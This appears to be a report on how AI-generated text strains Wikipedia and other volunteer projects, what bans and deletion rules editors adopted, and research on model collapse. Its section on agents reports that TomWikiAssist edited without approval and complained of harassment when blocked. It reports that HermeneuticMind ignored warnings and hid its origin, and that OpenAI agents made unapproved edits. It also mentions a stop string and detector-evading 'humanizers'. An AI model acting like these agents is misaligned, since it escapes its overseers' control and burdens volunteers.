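Complaints of overload go well beyond Wikipedia. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) compares the flood of AI submissions to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that it stops working. It argues that nearly every peer-production project faces this problem where people review and accept contributions, and that many open-source maintainers, journal editors and Wikipedia editors blame AI for unprecedented difficulties. It also credits AI with some useful and even ground-breaking contributions.

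Their accounts are good evidence that reviewers feel overworked, but they don't show how many hours reviewers have lost. Many were already short of time. Reeves and Simperl cite earlier work that found experienced Wikipedia editors spent so much time on administration and quality control that they had little left for writing. Contributors to the Korean edition were also getting older and busier with their jobs, according to one long-standing member.

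### Fewer visitors to Wikipedia

Wikipedia finds its new editors among its readers. Human page views from March to August 2025 were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The Wikimedia Foundation attributes much of the drop to people getting Wikipedia's information from chatbots and search summaries. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the foundation's warning that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content", and fewer people may donate.

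The 8% figure depends on telling human readers from bots. A surge of apparent readers from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots. If undetected bots also inflated the 2024 figures, the real fall was smaller than 8%.

One possible cause is AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. A University of Washington paper estimates that they reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Google disputes the referral metric.

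Losing readers doesn't necessarily mean losing editors. Someone who wanted only a date of birth was unlikely to rewrite the article, and the studies that Song and colleagues cite find only small effects on editing. Even if the number of editors fell by the full 8%, a pass through the Cebuano edition would take 7.4 years instead of 6.8. Doubling the number of new pages would do far more harm in most editions. A lasting decline in readership could still matter more than that, because communities are slow to replace the editors they lose.

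### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has lost far more activity than Wikipedia. The best-known estimate, from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), is that activity fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less.

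An earlier version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), compared Stack Overflow with four sites for which ChatGPT was a less practical substitute: its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two sites for mathematics questions. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% more than posts on the other sites. The estimate for questions alone was about 11% and statistically weaker. Voting patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the average quality of posts didn't change much.

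*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) argues that what looks like an effect of AI in such comparisons can be an older trend. It compares 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1%, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts had increased too little to hide the 8% decline that an earlier Reddit study reported.

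They then ran the same analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. It often produced apparent effects as large as the published ones, because the groups of communities were already following different trends. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18.3% after the launch, but they had been falling at about that rate for years.

This is a strong warning about studies that compare a community only with its own past. It applies less to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who also followed other sites over the same period. Their estimate could still include the effects of anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki measured drift on Reddit rather than Stack Overflow, and the two sites may have responded differently. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*,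 also found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers. They suggest that people go there partly for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot doesn't replace as easily.

Changes in what people ask on Stack Overflow are harder to explain as something that would have happened anyway. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions made up about 33% before ChatGPT and 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Subjects that already had many questions, on which a language model would have had the most training data, also lost share. There was no similar shift in subjects from 2019 to 2022, a comparable period before ChatGPT.

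These are shares of a shrinking total, so the number of advanced questions may not have risen. Given the shares above, it rose only if the total stayed above about 28% of its old level.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) raises a different objection, that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis. They would still be producing knowledge, but the public site would lose it, and other programmers can't find a private answer, vote on it or correct it. Losing basic questions may also make experts harder to replace, since those are the ones less experienced programmers can answer.

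## What rules have communities set, and have they worked?

A community that can't keep up with checking new text can limit how much people add, delete bad pages faster, or forbid some kinds of text. English Wikipedia has tried all three. Its rules for bots developed over two decades, but its main rules on chatbot text date from August 2025 or later, so there has been little time to see what effect they have.

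### Limits on entry

Bot approval comes before any pages exist, so a panel that rejects one bad template saves other volunteers thousands of checks, provided the operator asks for permission. In the 2022 debate on mass creation, editors also considered a noticeboard for discussing such projects and their sources, but the proposal failed (RoySmith, Katie and TheSandDoctor, 2022, *Arbitration Committee/Requests for comment/Article creation at scale/Closing statement*). Someone who uses an ordinary account and doesn't ask can still create many pages before anyone looks at the sources.

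Together, people using chatbots can add a lot of text without any of them breaking such limits. A thousand newcomers who each paste in one article add as much as one person who pastes in a thousand, but none of them is mass-creating articles. Korean Wikipedia could set a daily limit on WikiVault because the tool had a few dozen known users and tagged their edits.

Software can also warn people while they are editing. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia has warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. Every other edition got the same warning on 8 October. The warning needs no local volunteers, so it is useful in editions that have hardly any. But people can ignore it, and copying the text into a plain text file first would presumably remove the hidden data.

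### Deleting pages without a debate

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to delete some machine-written pages without the usual week of discussion. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes two grounds for deletion. One is a chatbot's remarks to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other is fabricated citations, which include papers that don't exist and sources on unrelated subjects, such as beetle research in an article on computer science.

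Neither test requires administrators to judge the prose. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* reports the argument, made by the people who wrote the rule, that a leftover chatbot remark suggests the contributor hadn't even proofread the page. Both tests therefore mostly catch careless people. The citation test would have missed most of the bad articles that Wiki Education found, because their sources were real and looked relevant.

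In August 2026, editors widened the rule to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added more technical signs that administrators can rely on (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026, *Again and Again*). The rule is now about who or what wrote a page, rather than whether a person had reviewed it.

Wikipedia has a separate procedure for contributors who have added chatbot text to many pages. Its guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one. They may do this if the contributor has been blocked for AI use, has stopped editing, or has admitted using AI and agreed to a clean-up. In other cases, editors must first agree on the removal at a noticeboard. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely machine-written. Articles that the contributor wrote alone can be deleted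 after five days if nobody objects. Anyone may restore removed text, but only after checking it against its sources and taking responsibility for it.

The guideline shifts the checking to people who want to keep an article. Suppose somebody has pasted in 40 articles with 30 citations each. At five minutes per citation, checking them all would take 100 hours. Under the guideline, an editor can propose all 40 for deletion in an afternoon, and only someone who wants to keep an article has to spend two and a half hours checking it. If ten of the 40 are sound, the edition loses them unless someone steps in. That risk seems reasonable on the English edition, which has many people who might do so.

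### Bans on machine-written text

Editors of the English Wikipedia took a long time to agree on a ban. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) reports that earlier proposals failed because people wanted a change but found each draft too vague or too rigid. A short guideline of 24 November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, covered only articles that a language model had written "from scratch", so people could still add chatbot-written paragraphs to existing articles.

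The guideline of 20 March 2026 closed that gap by banning editors from using language models to generate or rewrite any article text. Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2. The news report *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) also covers the guideline and calls the support "SNOW-like", Wikipedia slang for a result so lopsided that more debate would be pointless.

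The guideline allows two exceptions. Editors may use a model to copyedit their own writing, though the guideline warns that even a copyedit can change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it. They may also use a model to translate an article from another Wikipedia. They must know the other language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct, and they must check the original's sources, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The errors in OKA's translations show why checking the sources matters.

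German editors had adopted a broader ban in February, when the English rule still covered only new articles. The German rule forbids articles generated with language models but allows machine translation, research with AI and the use of AI to find errors. Since March the two editions' rules have been fairly similar. Almost two thirds of voters supported the German rule, compared with about 95% for the English one if Quartz's count is right.

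Under a ban, editors no longer have to show that an article is bad, but they do have to show that a machine wrote it. Under the English guideline, they should not rely on style alone, because some people write much like chatbots. They should also check whether the text follows the content rules and look at the contributor's recent edits, which is close to the source checking they would do without a ban.

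### What small editions can enforce

Wikimedia lets each community set these rules, as it did when it refused to close the Cebuano edition. Small editions' rules about bots, such as the Lombard moratorium, are better documented than any rules they have made about chatbots.

Deleting a page requires an administrator, and some editions have very few. Bluerasberry and colleagues count 11 active administrators on the Serbian edition, which has over 713,000 articles, or about 65,000 per administrator. The English edition had 411, its record low, but with roughly seven million articles that is still only about 17,000 each. An edition with as few administrators as the Serbian one can easily copy the English rules but may not have enough people to apply them.

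Giving administrators more power is also risky when there are few of them. In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned six Serbian editors, at least three of them administrators, from all its projects. It gave no public reasons, but the bans followed a long controversy over political bias. A group of nationalist editors had earlier taken control of the Croatian edition and kept it by using blocks, bans and fake accounts. A group like that could accuse its opponents of using a chatbot and delete their work under presumptive removal. Warnings built into the editing software are a weaker measure but carry less of this risk.

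### Agents that edit by themselves

Rules older than the March ban were enough for English Wikipedia editors to act against TomWikiAssist, the agent that chose its own articles. It had no approval as a bot, and it had written new articles with a language model, which the November guideline forbade. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude, and according to The Wikipedian, one editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude-based systems stop. The agent stopped, and another editor blocked the account.

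Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length on its talk page and named a person as its operator. An editor tried the string again, but it no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent then filed a complaint that editors had been uncivil and harassed it. Editors also took away its access to the talk page, where it had caused more work than in the encyclopedia.

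Naming the operator raised a problem that the bot policy didn't address. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a contributor's identity, but it also holds operators responsible for their bots. Nobody could tell whether the name was correct or who was to blame for publishing it.

TomWikiAssist at least disclosed that it was an agent. On 19 March editors reported another account, HermeneuticMind, as a suspected agent. It ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that hid where it was running, and they blocked it as well. Some editors argued that the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered such accounts. Others replied that the rule was meant for programs that edit very fast, while an agent can work at a person's pace. Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, worried about volume, telling Reporters' Lab that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". An operator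 could run an agent either way, and slow editing is harder to detect.

In October 2026, after reports of OpenAI's agents misusing other websites, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its records and found unapproved edits that it attributes to the agents. None were on pages that general readers see, and the foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Some of the edits were attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites, Greig reports.

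The damage to the encyclopedia was therefore slight. The foundation was more concerned about how hard the activity had been to find, and it asked AI companies to make their agents easy for nonprofit site owners to identify. Volunteers can't achieve that with a rule of their own, because only the company can reliably label all its agents. If volunteers block one account, the agents may turn up under another.

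### Abstract Wikipedia

The rules so far govern finished text. Abstract Wikipedia, a Wikimedia Foundation project, instead stores statements and generates sentences from them. For example, a contributor selects the relation "capital of" and the Wikidata entries for Berlin and Germany. Functions, small programs that volunteers write on a companion site named Wikifunctions, turn this into "Berlin is the capital of Germany" in English and "Berlin ist die Hauptstadt Deutschlands" in German. The German function has to add an ending to the country's name.

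Like Lsjbot, Abstract Wikipedia fills in fixed templates and needs no language model. But Lsjbot saved a separate page in each language, and correcting the database didn't fix those pages. Abstract Wikipedia generates the text in every language from the same statement, so corrections and mistakes both reach every language. Those mistakes include bad merges in Wikidata, like the one that mixed up two Brooklyn parks.

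Small-language communities could save a lot of work. If the articles use 200 sentence patterns, a language needs 200 functions to display every article, whether there are 1,000 or 100,000. Someone who knows the grammar has to write those functions or work with a programmer, and a wrong word ending in one function would appear in every article that uses that pattern.

According to the MacArthur Foundation's website, the project will give every Wikipedia "a strong base of articles" within "a short timeframe". The Wikimedia Foundation approved the project in 2020 and expected the first articles in 2023. By January 2023, four Google fellows who had worked on it were warning of a "substantial risk of failure". They wanted the project to build on existing text-generation software. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that such software couldn't handle some languages, including many African ones.

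A public preview opened in March 2026. According to Wikimedia's list of milestones, the site passed 500 pages on 6 April and 1,000 on 10 April. The first version was "local-only", according to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' task tracker, so the articles appeared only on the project's own site. The foundation planned to connect it to the language editions between July and September.

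In July a volunteer called Qcne opened a debate on whether the project should continue. John Samuel objected on Wikifunctions' *Project chat* that four months was too short a trial and that the preview had shown the idea was technically feasible. Qcne replied that if it was too early to evaluate the project, it was also too early to release it.

Amir Aharoni, who has spent more than sixteen years promoting translation, raised a more practical problem on the same page. When he selected German or French, he rarely found a fully translated article. Igbo-speaking volunteers had translated many of the functions' names, but he saw no evidence that this had produced readable articles in Igbo. Another contributor agreed that few functions worked in languages other than English. Denny Vrandečić, who proposed the project, replied that he had watched people at a conference write articles in Japanese,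 French and Tyap, a Nigerian language. He also said the Tyap editor could use the site only because he spoke English. As of mid-2026, the system still worked best in English, where it was least needed.

### Whether flagged text has declined

The March ban came too late to explain much of the fall in flagged English articles and drafts between the end of 2025 and early 2026. Speedy deletion and the November guideline came early enough, but no one has shown that either caused the fall. Speedy deletion could also lower the figure without changing what people submit, if the count excludes deleted pages.

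Wiki Education has better evidence, because it can follow its students from term to term. Pangram flagged almost none of the text they added before ChatGPT, but the share rose steadily to a peak in spring 2025. That autumn, the organisation began telling participants never to paste in chatbot text. It added training on the subject and emailed people automatically when Pangram flagged their work. The share fell to just above 10%. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises, so live articles probably contained less.

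The timing suggests the programme worked, because a steady rise turned into a fall just as it began. But it had no comparison group, and students may have learned to disguise chatbot text instead of giving it up. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much machine text Pangram misses, and it expects "humanizers", programs that reword such text to fool detectors, to improve. A rough comparison with LessWrong suggests that disguise doesn't explain the whole fall. Pangram flagged most newcomers' posts there in 2026, so it was still catching a lot of chatbot text from people without the programme's training.

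Other communities would struggle to copy the programme, even if it caused the whole decline. Wiki Education has paid staff and can email its participants, most of whom are students whose instructors see the alerts. In a survey, 87% of instructors who had received alerts found them useful. A volunteer who leaves a message for an anonymous newcomer has none of these advantages and may never get a reply.

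### False accusations and well-checked text

If a ban reduces machine writing, a larger share of a detector's remaining flags will be wrong. The table assumes the detector catches 90% of machine-written articles.

| New articles written by machines | Wrong flags, if 1% of human articles set it off | Wrong flags, if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 17% | 2% |
| 1% | 52% | 10% |

If a ban were very successful, more than half of the less accurate detector's flags would fall on innocent people. A good detector would greatly reduce this problem, but editors who go by stock phrases and punctuation may well have a false positive rate above 1%. False accusations could also drive away newcomers, who were already more likely to leave after an unexplained revert.

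Editors who judge by style can also miss bad text. In its guide to signs of AI writing, Wikipedia asks editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem, because removing them may only make the text harder to detect.

The best argument for judging text by its sources instead of its origin is that readers are no worse off if a chatbot wrote a sentence that someone has properly checked. English Wikipedia partly follows this reasoning, since an editor who reviews presumptively removed text may restore it. Wiki Education likewise allows flagged text when the participant can quote the source passage that supports each claim. Some volunteers would go much further. In *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, carwilb mentions a conference talk that promoted a "release the bots" approach.

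Other editors can't see whether anyone did the checking, so without a ban they have to take a stranger's word for it. Hannah Clover, who supports the ban, praised it to Reporters' Lab as simple and clear. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models make things up less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He would let AI agents alert editors to news they might miss, but not edit articles.

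Better models could eventually resolve Wales's objection, but not the one raised by Barkeep49, an influential editor who told Reporters' Lab, "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans." That is a view about what the encyclopedia is for, which no accuracy test could settle.

For people who care mainly about accuracy, Wiki Education's demand for quotations looks like the most promising alternative to a ban. If a quotation cuts the time to check a citation from five minutes to one, checking an article with 30 citations takes half an hour instead of two and a half hours. Chatbots can also invent quotations, so someone would still have to open a few of the sources. Checking five quotations at random would expose at least one false quotation about two-thirds of the time if a fifth of them were false, but less than a quarter of the time if only one in twenty were.

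## Does training on machine-written text make language models worse?

Editors who remove chatbot text from Wikipedia also clean up material that companies use to train new language models. How much this helps the models depends on how such text affects training. When each model learns only from the output of the one before it, the models get steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. But developers don't normally train models that way, and carefully chosen machine-written text often improves a model when mixed with human text. There is less evidence on the unlabelled machine text that crawlers collect from the web. It suggests no large harm so far, but most of the tests would not detect a loss of rare facts, which in theory is the first harm to appear.

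### A bell curve trained on its own output

The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, instead of a language model. There are only two numbers to estimate, the mean and the variance, which measures how widely values spread around the mean. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of *n* people, fits a bell curve to them and throws the measurements away. The researcher then draws *n* imaginary heights from the curve, fits a second curve to those, and so on.

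The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which fits the sample slightly better than the true mean does. The fitted variance therefore comes out too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After *t* rounds, the expected variance is

original variance × (1 − 1/n)<sup>t</sup>

With 100 heights per round, each round loses 1% of the variance on average, so an average of about 37% remains after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep much more of the variance raise that average, and in the median run only about 13% remains.

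Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99% of the original variance. The mean also drifts, because later rounds include no real heights to correct it.

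Large samples slow this down. With a million heights per round, 100 rounds would reduce the expected variance by about 0.01%. Language models train on trillions of words, so chance alone will hardly affect anything that many documents mention.

### Why rare facts disappear first

A fact that only a few sentences mention can disappear even from a huge training set. Suppose three sentences mention a certain village, and a model generates each sentence at the same rate as it appears in the training set. A new training set of the same size, written by the model, will contain three such sentences on average, but by chance it may contain five, or one. About 5% of the time it will contain none, and then no later model can learn that the village exists.

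A fact with *k* mentions has about an e<sup>−k</sup> chance of dropping out of the next training set. A fact that survives can still drop out later, because the chance each time depends only on its latest number of mentions.

| Mentions in the original text | Gone after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
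| 100 | practically never | practically never | practically never |

Language models usually favour likely wording, which makes rare facts rarer in their output. They also make errors that aren't due to chance. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks, which would be a poor fit even with unlimited data.

Experiments with real models show a similar order of events. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that performance on rare entities declines early. Encyclopedias cover many such entities, including villages, beetles and minor politicians that few other pages describe.

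### The experiment that made the idea famous

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a Meta language model that was small even in 2024. They fine-tuned it (trained the existing model further) on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation of the model on the results.

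When later models trained on none of the original articles, their perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28, meaning that they predicted it less well. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models wrote more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

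The result is historically important, but the damage was smaller than its reputation suggests. OPT-125m scored 115 before it had seen any of the articles, so the later generations had still learned a lot from machine-written copies. Performance degraded only slightly when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at each generation. The method also increased the loss of variety, because the model searched for the most probable continuation instead of choosing words partly at random.

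### Adding new data instead of replacing the old

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't throw away their old data for each new model. Meta trained the first version of its Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. The researchers therefore compared two procedures, one that replaces the previous training data with each model's output and one that adds the output to everything collected so far, including the original human data.

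The main result is a proof about linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, such as a house's price from its floor area and number of rooms. The first model learns from real prices. The next model learns from the first model's predictions for the same houses, with random noise added.

Let *d* be the number of inputs, *T* the number of houses and σ² the variance of the noise. If the new prices replace the old ones, the error after *g* generations is

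σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × g

If the new prices join the old ones, it is

σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. The tenth generation's noise affects only a tenth of the data, and because the formula measures squared error, it adds a hundredth as much to the sum as the first generation's.

The next table takes the first model's error as 1. The last column is a rough comparison that assumes many more houses than inputs.

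| Generation | Replace | Replace, with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate | Same amount of data, all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The third column shows that if each generation trains on a larger set that is entirely synthetic, the error grows more slowly but never stops growing.

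The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent and equally variable, and that every generation adds the same amount of equally noisy data. It also assumes that nobody deletes the real prices. One assumption is pessimistic, which is that no new human data arrives, so only a tenth of the data is real by the tenth generation.

A model can still get worse when its error is bounded. The model in the "accumulate" column has a hundred times as much data by the end, yet it is worse than when it started. The same amount of real data would have made it far better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also objects that models trained on accumulated data do worse than models trained only on real data.

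Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on short children's stories. When they replaced the stories with the previous model's output, each generation was worse than the last. By the eighth generation, one model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When they kept the original stories and added each model's output, the models got no worse and sometimes improved. Under replacement, models got worse faster if they stuck more closely to likely words when generating text.

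The results for image models were less reassuring. Even with accumulation, the average error of a model trained on photographs of faces grew, though slowly. The model still produced both men and women, but it seemed to stop producing details such as glasses, which looks like another loss of rare features.

It is also unclear how well accumulation describes the web. Common Crawl keeps its old copies of pages, so a developer who uses the whole archive accumulates text. But if a website rewrites its old pages with a chatbot, a developer who collects only the current versions gets only the replacements.

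### The effect of a small, fixed share

Even if machine text never takes over, it could limit how much a model gains from more data. Developers use scaling laws to predict how far a model's error will fall as they add data. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) described model collapse as a change in those laws. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) worked out what happens when a constant share of the training data is synthetic.

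This too is a result about linear regression. With *N* examples in total, a share *p* of which are synthetic, the error is roughly

σ²d ÷ N + p²c²

Here c² measures how much the rule that generated the synthetic examples differs from the true one. Suppose the machine that prices the houses overvalues bathrooms. Random noise averages out as the model trains on more houses, so the first term shrinks. But the machine overvalues bathrooms every time, so the second term does not shrink.

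The next table shows errors in ten-thousandths, for an invented case with σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1.

| Examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 1 million | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

With 10% synthetic data, collecting a thousand times as many examples barely helps. With 1%, the error floor is a hundred times lower and matters only once the model is already very accurate. The paper correctly warns that as little as 1% can cause collapse, by which it means that improvement eventually stops, not that the model becomes useless. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%, but the formula has no threshold. Any fixed share leaves a floor, and at 0.1% it would be a hundred times lower again.

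This result is compatible with the one about accumulation, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues found an upper limit on the error and Dohmatob and colleagues found a lower one. Which limit matters more depends on whether the worry is that models will get worse or that they will fail to improve.

Under the formula, halving the synthetic share cuts the floor to a quarter, and better synthetic data lowers it by reducing c². Giving synthetic examples less weight also lowers the floor, but the developer must first identify them, and the floor disappears only when their weight reaches zero.

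The evidence from language models is more limited. Dohmatob and colleagues mixed synthetic stories into the training data of a small model, GPT-2, and found that moderate amounts slowed its improvement. They expected the improvement to level off with more data, but their experiment didn't reach that point. In both this experiment and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test on stories, other language models had written the stories used as original data, so neither shows what happens to the variety of human writing.

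Later work mostly looks for how much human data would prevent collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises a 2025 proof that models stay within a fixed distance of the real distribution if every generation keeps some constant fraction of real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that more real data is needed than earlier work implied. Neither gives a percentage that a developer could apply to the web.

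### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some papers define it as a rise in error on real data, which may be any rise, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Others define it as the model's output losing its variety or its rare cases, or filling up with things that never occurred in the real data. Dohmatob and colleagues use the term to mean that extra data stops helping.

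Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues called it evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare cases, but what they prove for bell curves is that the distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth occurs because the mean drifts away, and that losing rare cases would not cause it.

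Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions of model collapse depend on unrealistic conditions, mainly that developers delete all earlier data. They aren't neutral, since Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study. But they agree with Shumailov and colleagues that the threat to rare cases is real and that losing such cases could disproportionately harm marginalised groups.

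### Machine text that developers choose

Many developers now deliberately add machine-written text to pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They usually produce this text by having a language model rewrite web pages. For one dataset, Nemotron-CC, researchers rewrote two trillion tokens this way.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters to see when machine-written training text helps. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages, either in clear prose like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. The same model also wrote new "textbook" chapters from only keywords or an outline, filling in the content from what it had learned in training.

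Models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbooks alone were clearly worse, and so was a mixture of two thirds textbooks and one third web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens.

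The difference fits the formula with c². A rewritten page keeps most of the facts from the human-written original, while a generated textbook chapter contains whatever the model can reproduce from its training. Kang and colleagues write that the textbook mixtures show the patterns that model collapse predicts, and that the rewritten pages don't. A Wikipedia article that a chatbot wrote without a source text is more like the textbooks.

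The study measured the speed-up against unfiltered web pages, and almost any cleaning might have helped, so the result should be discounted somewhat. The study covers only one generation of training, so it can't show whether small losses would build up over several. Larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text slightly less well than smaller ones, and the best commercial models are far larger than any in the study.

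Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, made a harder comparison, against web text that others had already filtered. They trained models on half original and half rewritten pages from the best part of FineWeb, a large collection of English web pages, and averaged the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

| Training text | Average score |
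|---|---|
| Best FineWeb pages alone | 11.82 |
| Half rewritten as passages of extracted facts | 11.81 |
| Half rewritten in Wikipedia's style | 13.14 |
| DCLM, the best purely human-sourced web collection tested | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.31 |

A model can do better when half its training text has been rewritten by another model than when all of it comes from carefully filtered web pages. The format of the rewritten text mattered a great deal, but the size of the rewriting model hardly mattered above about a billion parameters. That makes sense if the rewriting model mainly rearranges what is already on the page. Some of the gain may come from practice at answering questions, since most of the tests consist of questions and the best formats include them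 too.

Neither study directly tested whether models still knew rare facts. Kang and colleagues came closest when they looked at individual words. Models did worse on words that were common in the test text but rare or absent in training. Plain web text covered the widest range of words but wasn't the best training text overall, so a model can improve on average while losing some rarer vocabulary.

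### Machine text that crawlers pick up

A developer who rewrites pages for training knows which text is synthetic, decides how much to use and can drop a bad batch. Developers have no such knowledge or control over the machine-written pages in a web crawl, which are unlabelled, make up a growing share of the crawl and weren't chosen for their content.

The best direct test comes from Hugging Face, the company that built the FineWeb dataset. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the company filtered 96 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between 2013 and 2024, to produce 15 trillion tokens. In an accompanying report, Hugging Face compared the snapshots by training two models of 1.8 billion parameters on each one, 192 in all, using 27 billion tokens for each model.

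The most recent snapshots did well. To see whether they contained more machine text, the researchers counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023, then rose steeply. The researchers concluded that the new text didn't drastically harm the models and might even have helped.

This is evidence against large, sudden damage but not much evidence against subtler damage. Some older snapshots produced much better results than others for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, so an unrelated difference could have hidden a small loss. The tests mostly covered common knowledge, and Hugging Face warned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs. The comparison ended in 2024, and about a quarter of crawlable pages now contain machine text. Repeating the comparison with the 2026 snapshots and questions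 about obscure subjects would be far more informative.

Filtering doesn't keep machine-written text out of training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) ran an AI detector on FineWeb and Nemotron and found that the estimated probability that text was machine-written stayed flat until ChatGPT's release, then rose sharply.

Filters for training data sometimes let even nonsense through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for the output of Nepenthes, a tool that lures crawlers into a maze of meaningless pages. Nepenthes generates text without a language model, based on which words tend to follow which. One such page had reached the training dataset FineWeb and included the claim that the Red Sox "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. The paper's reproduction of the filtering let through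 3% of the maze pages.

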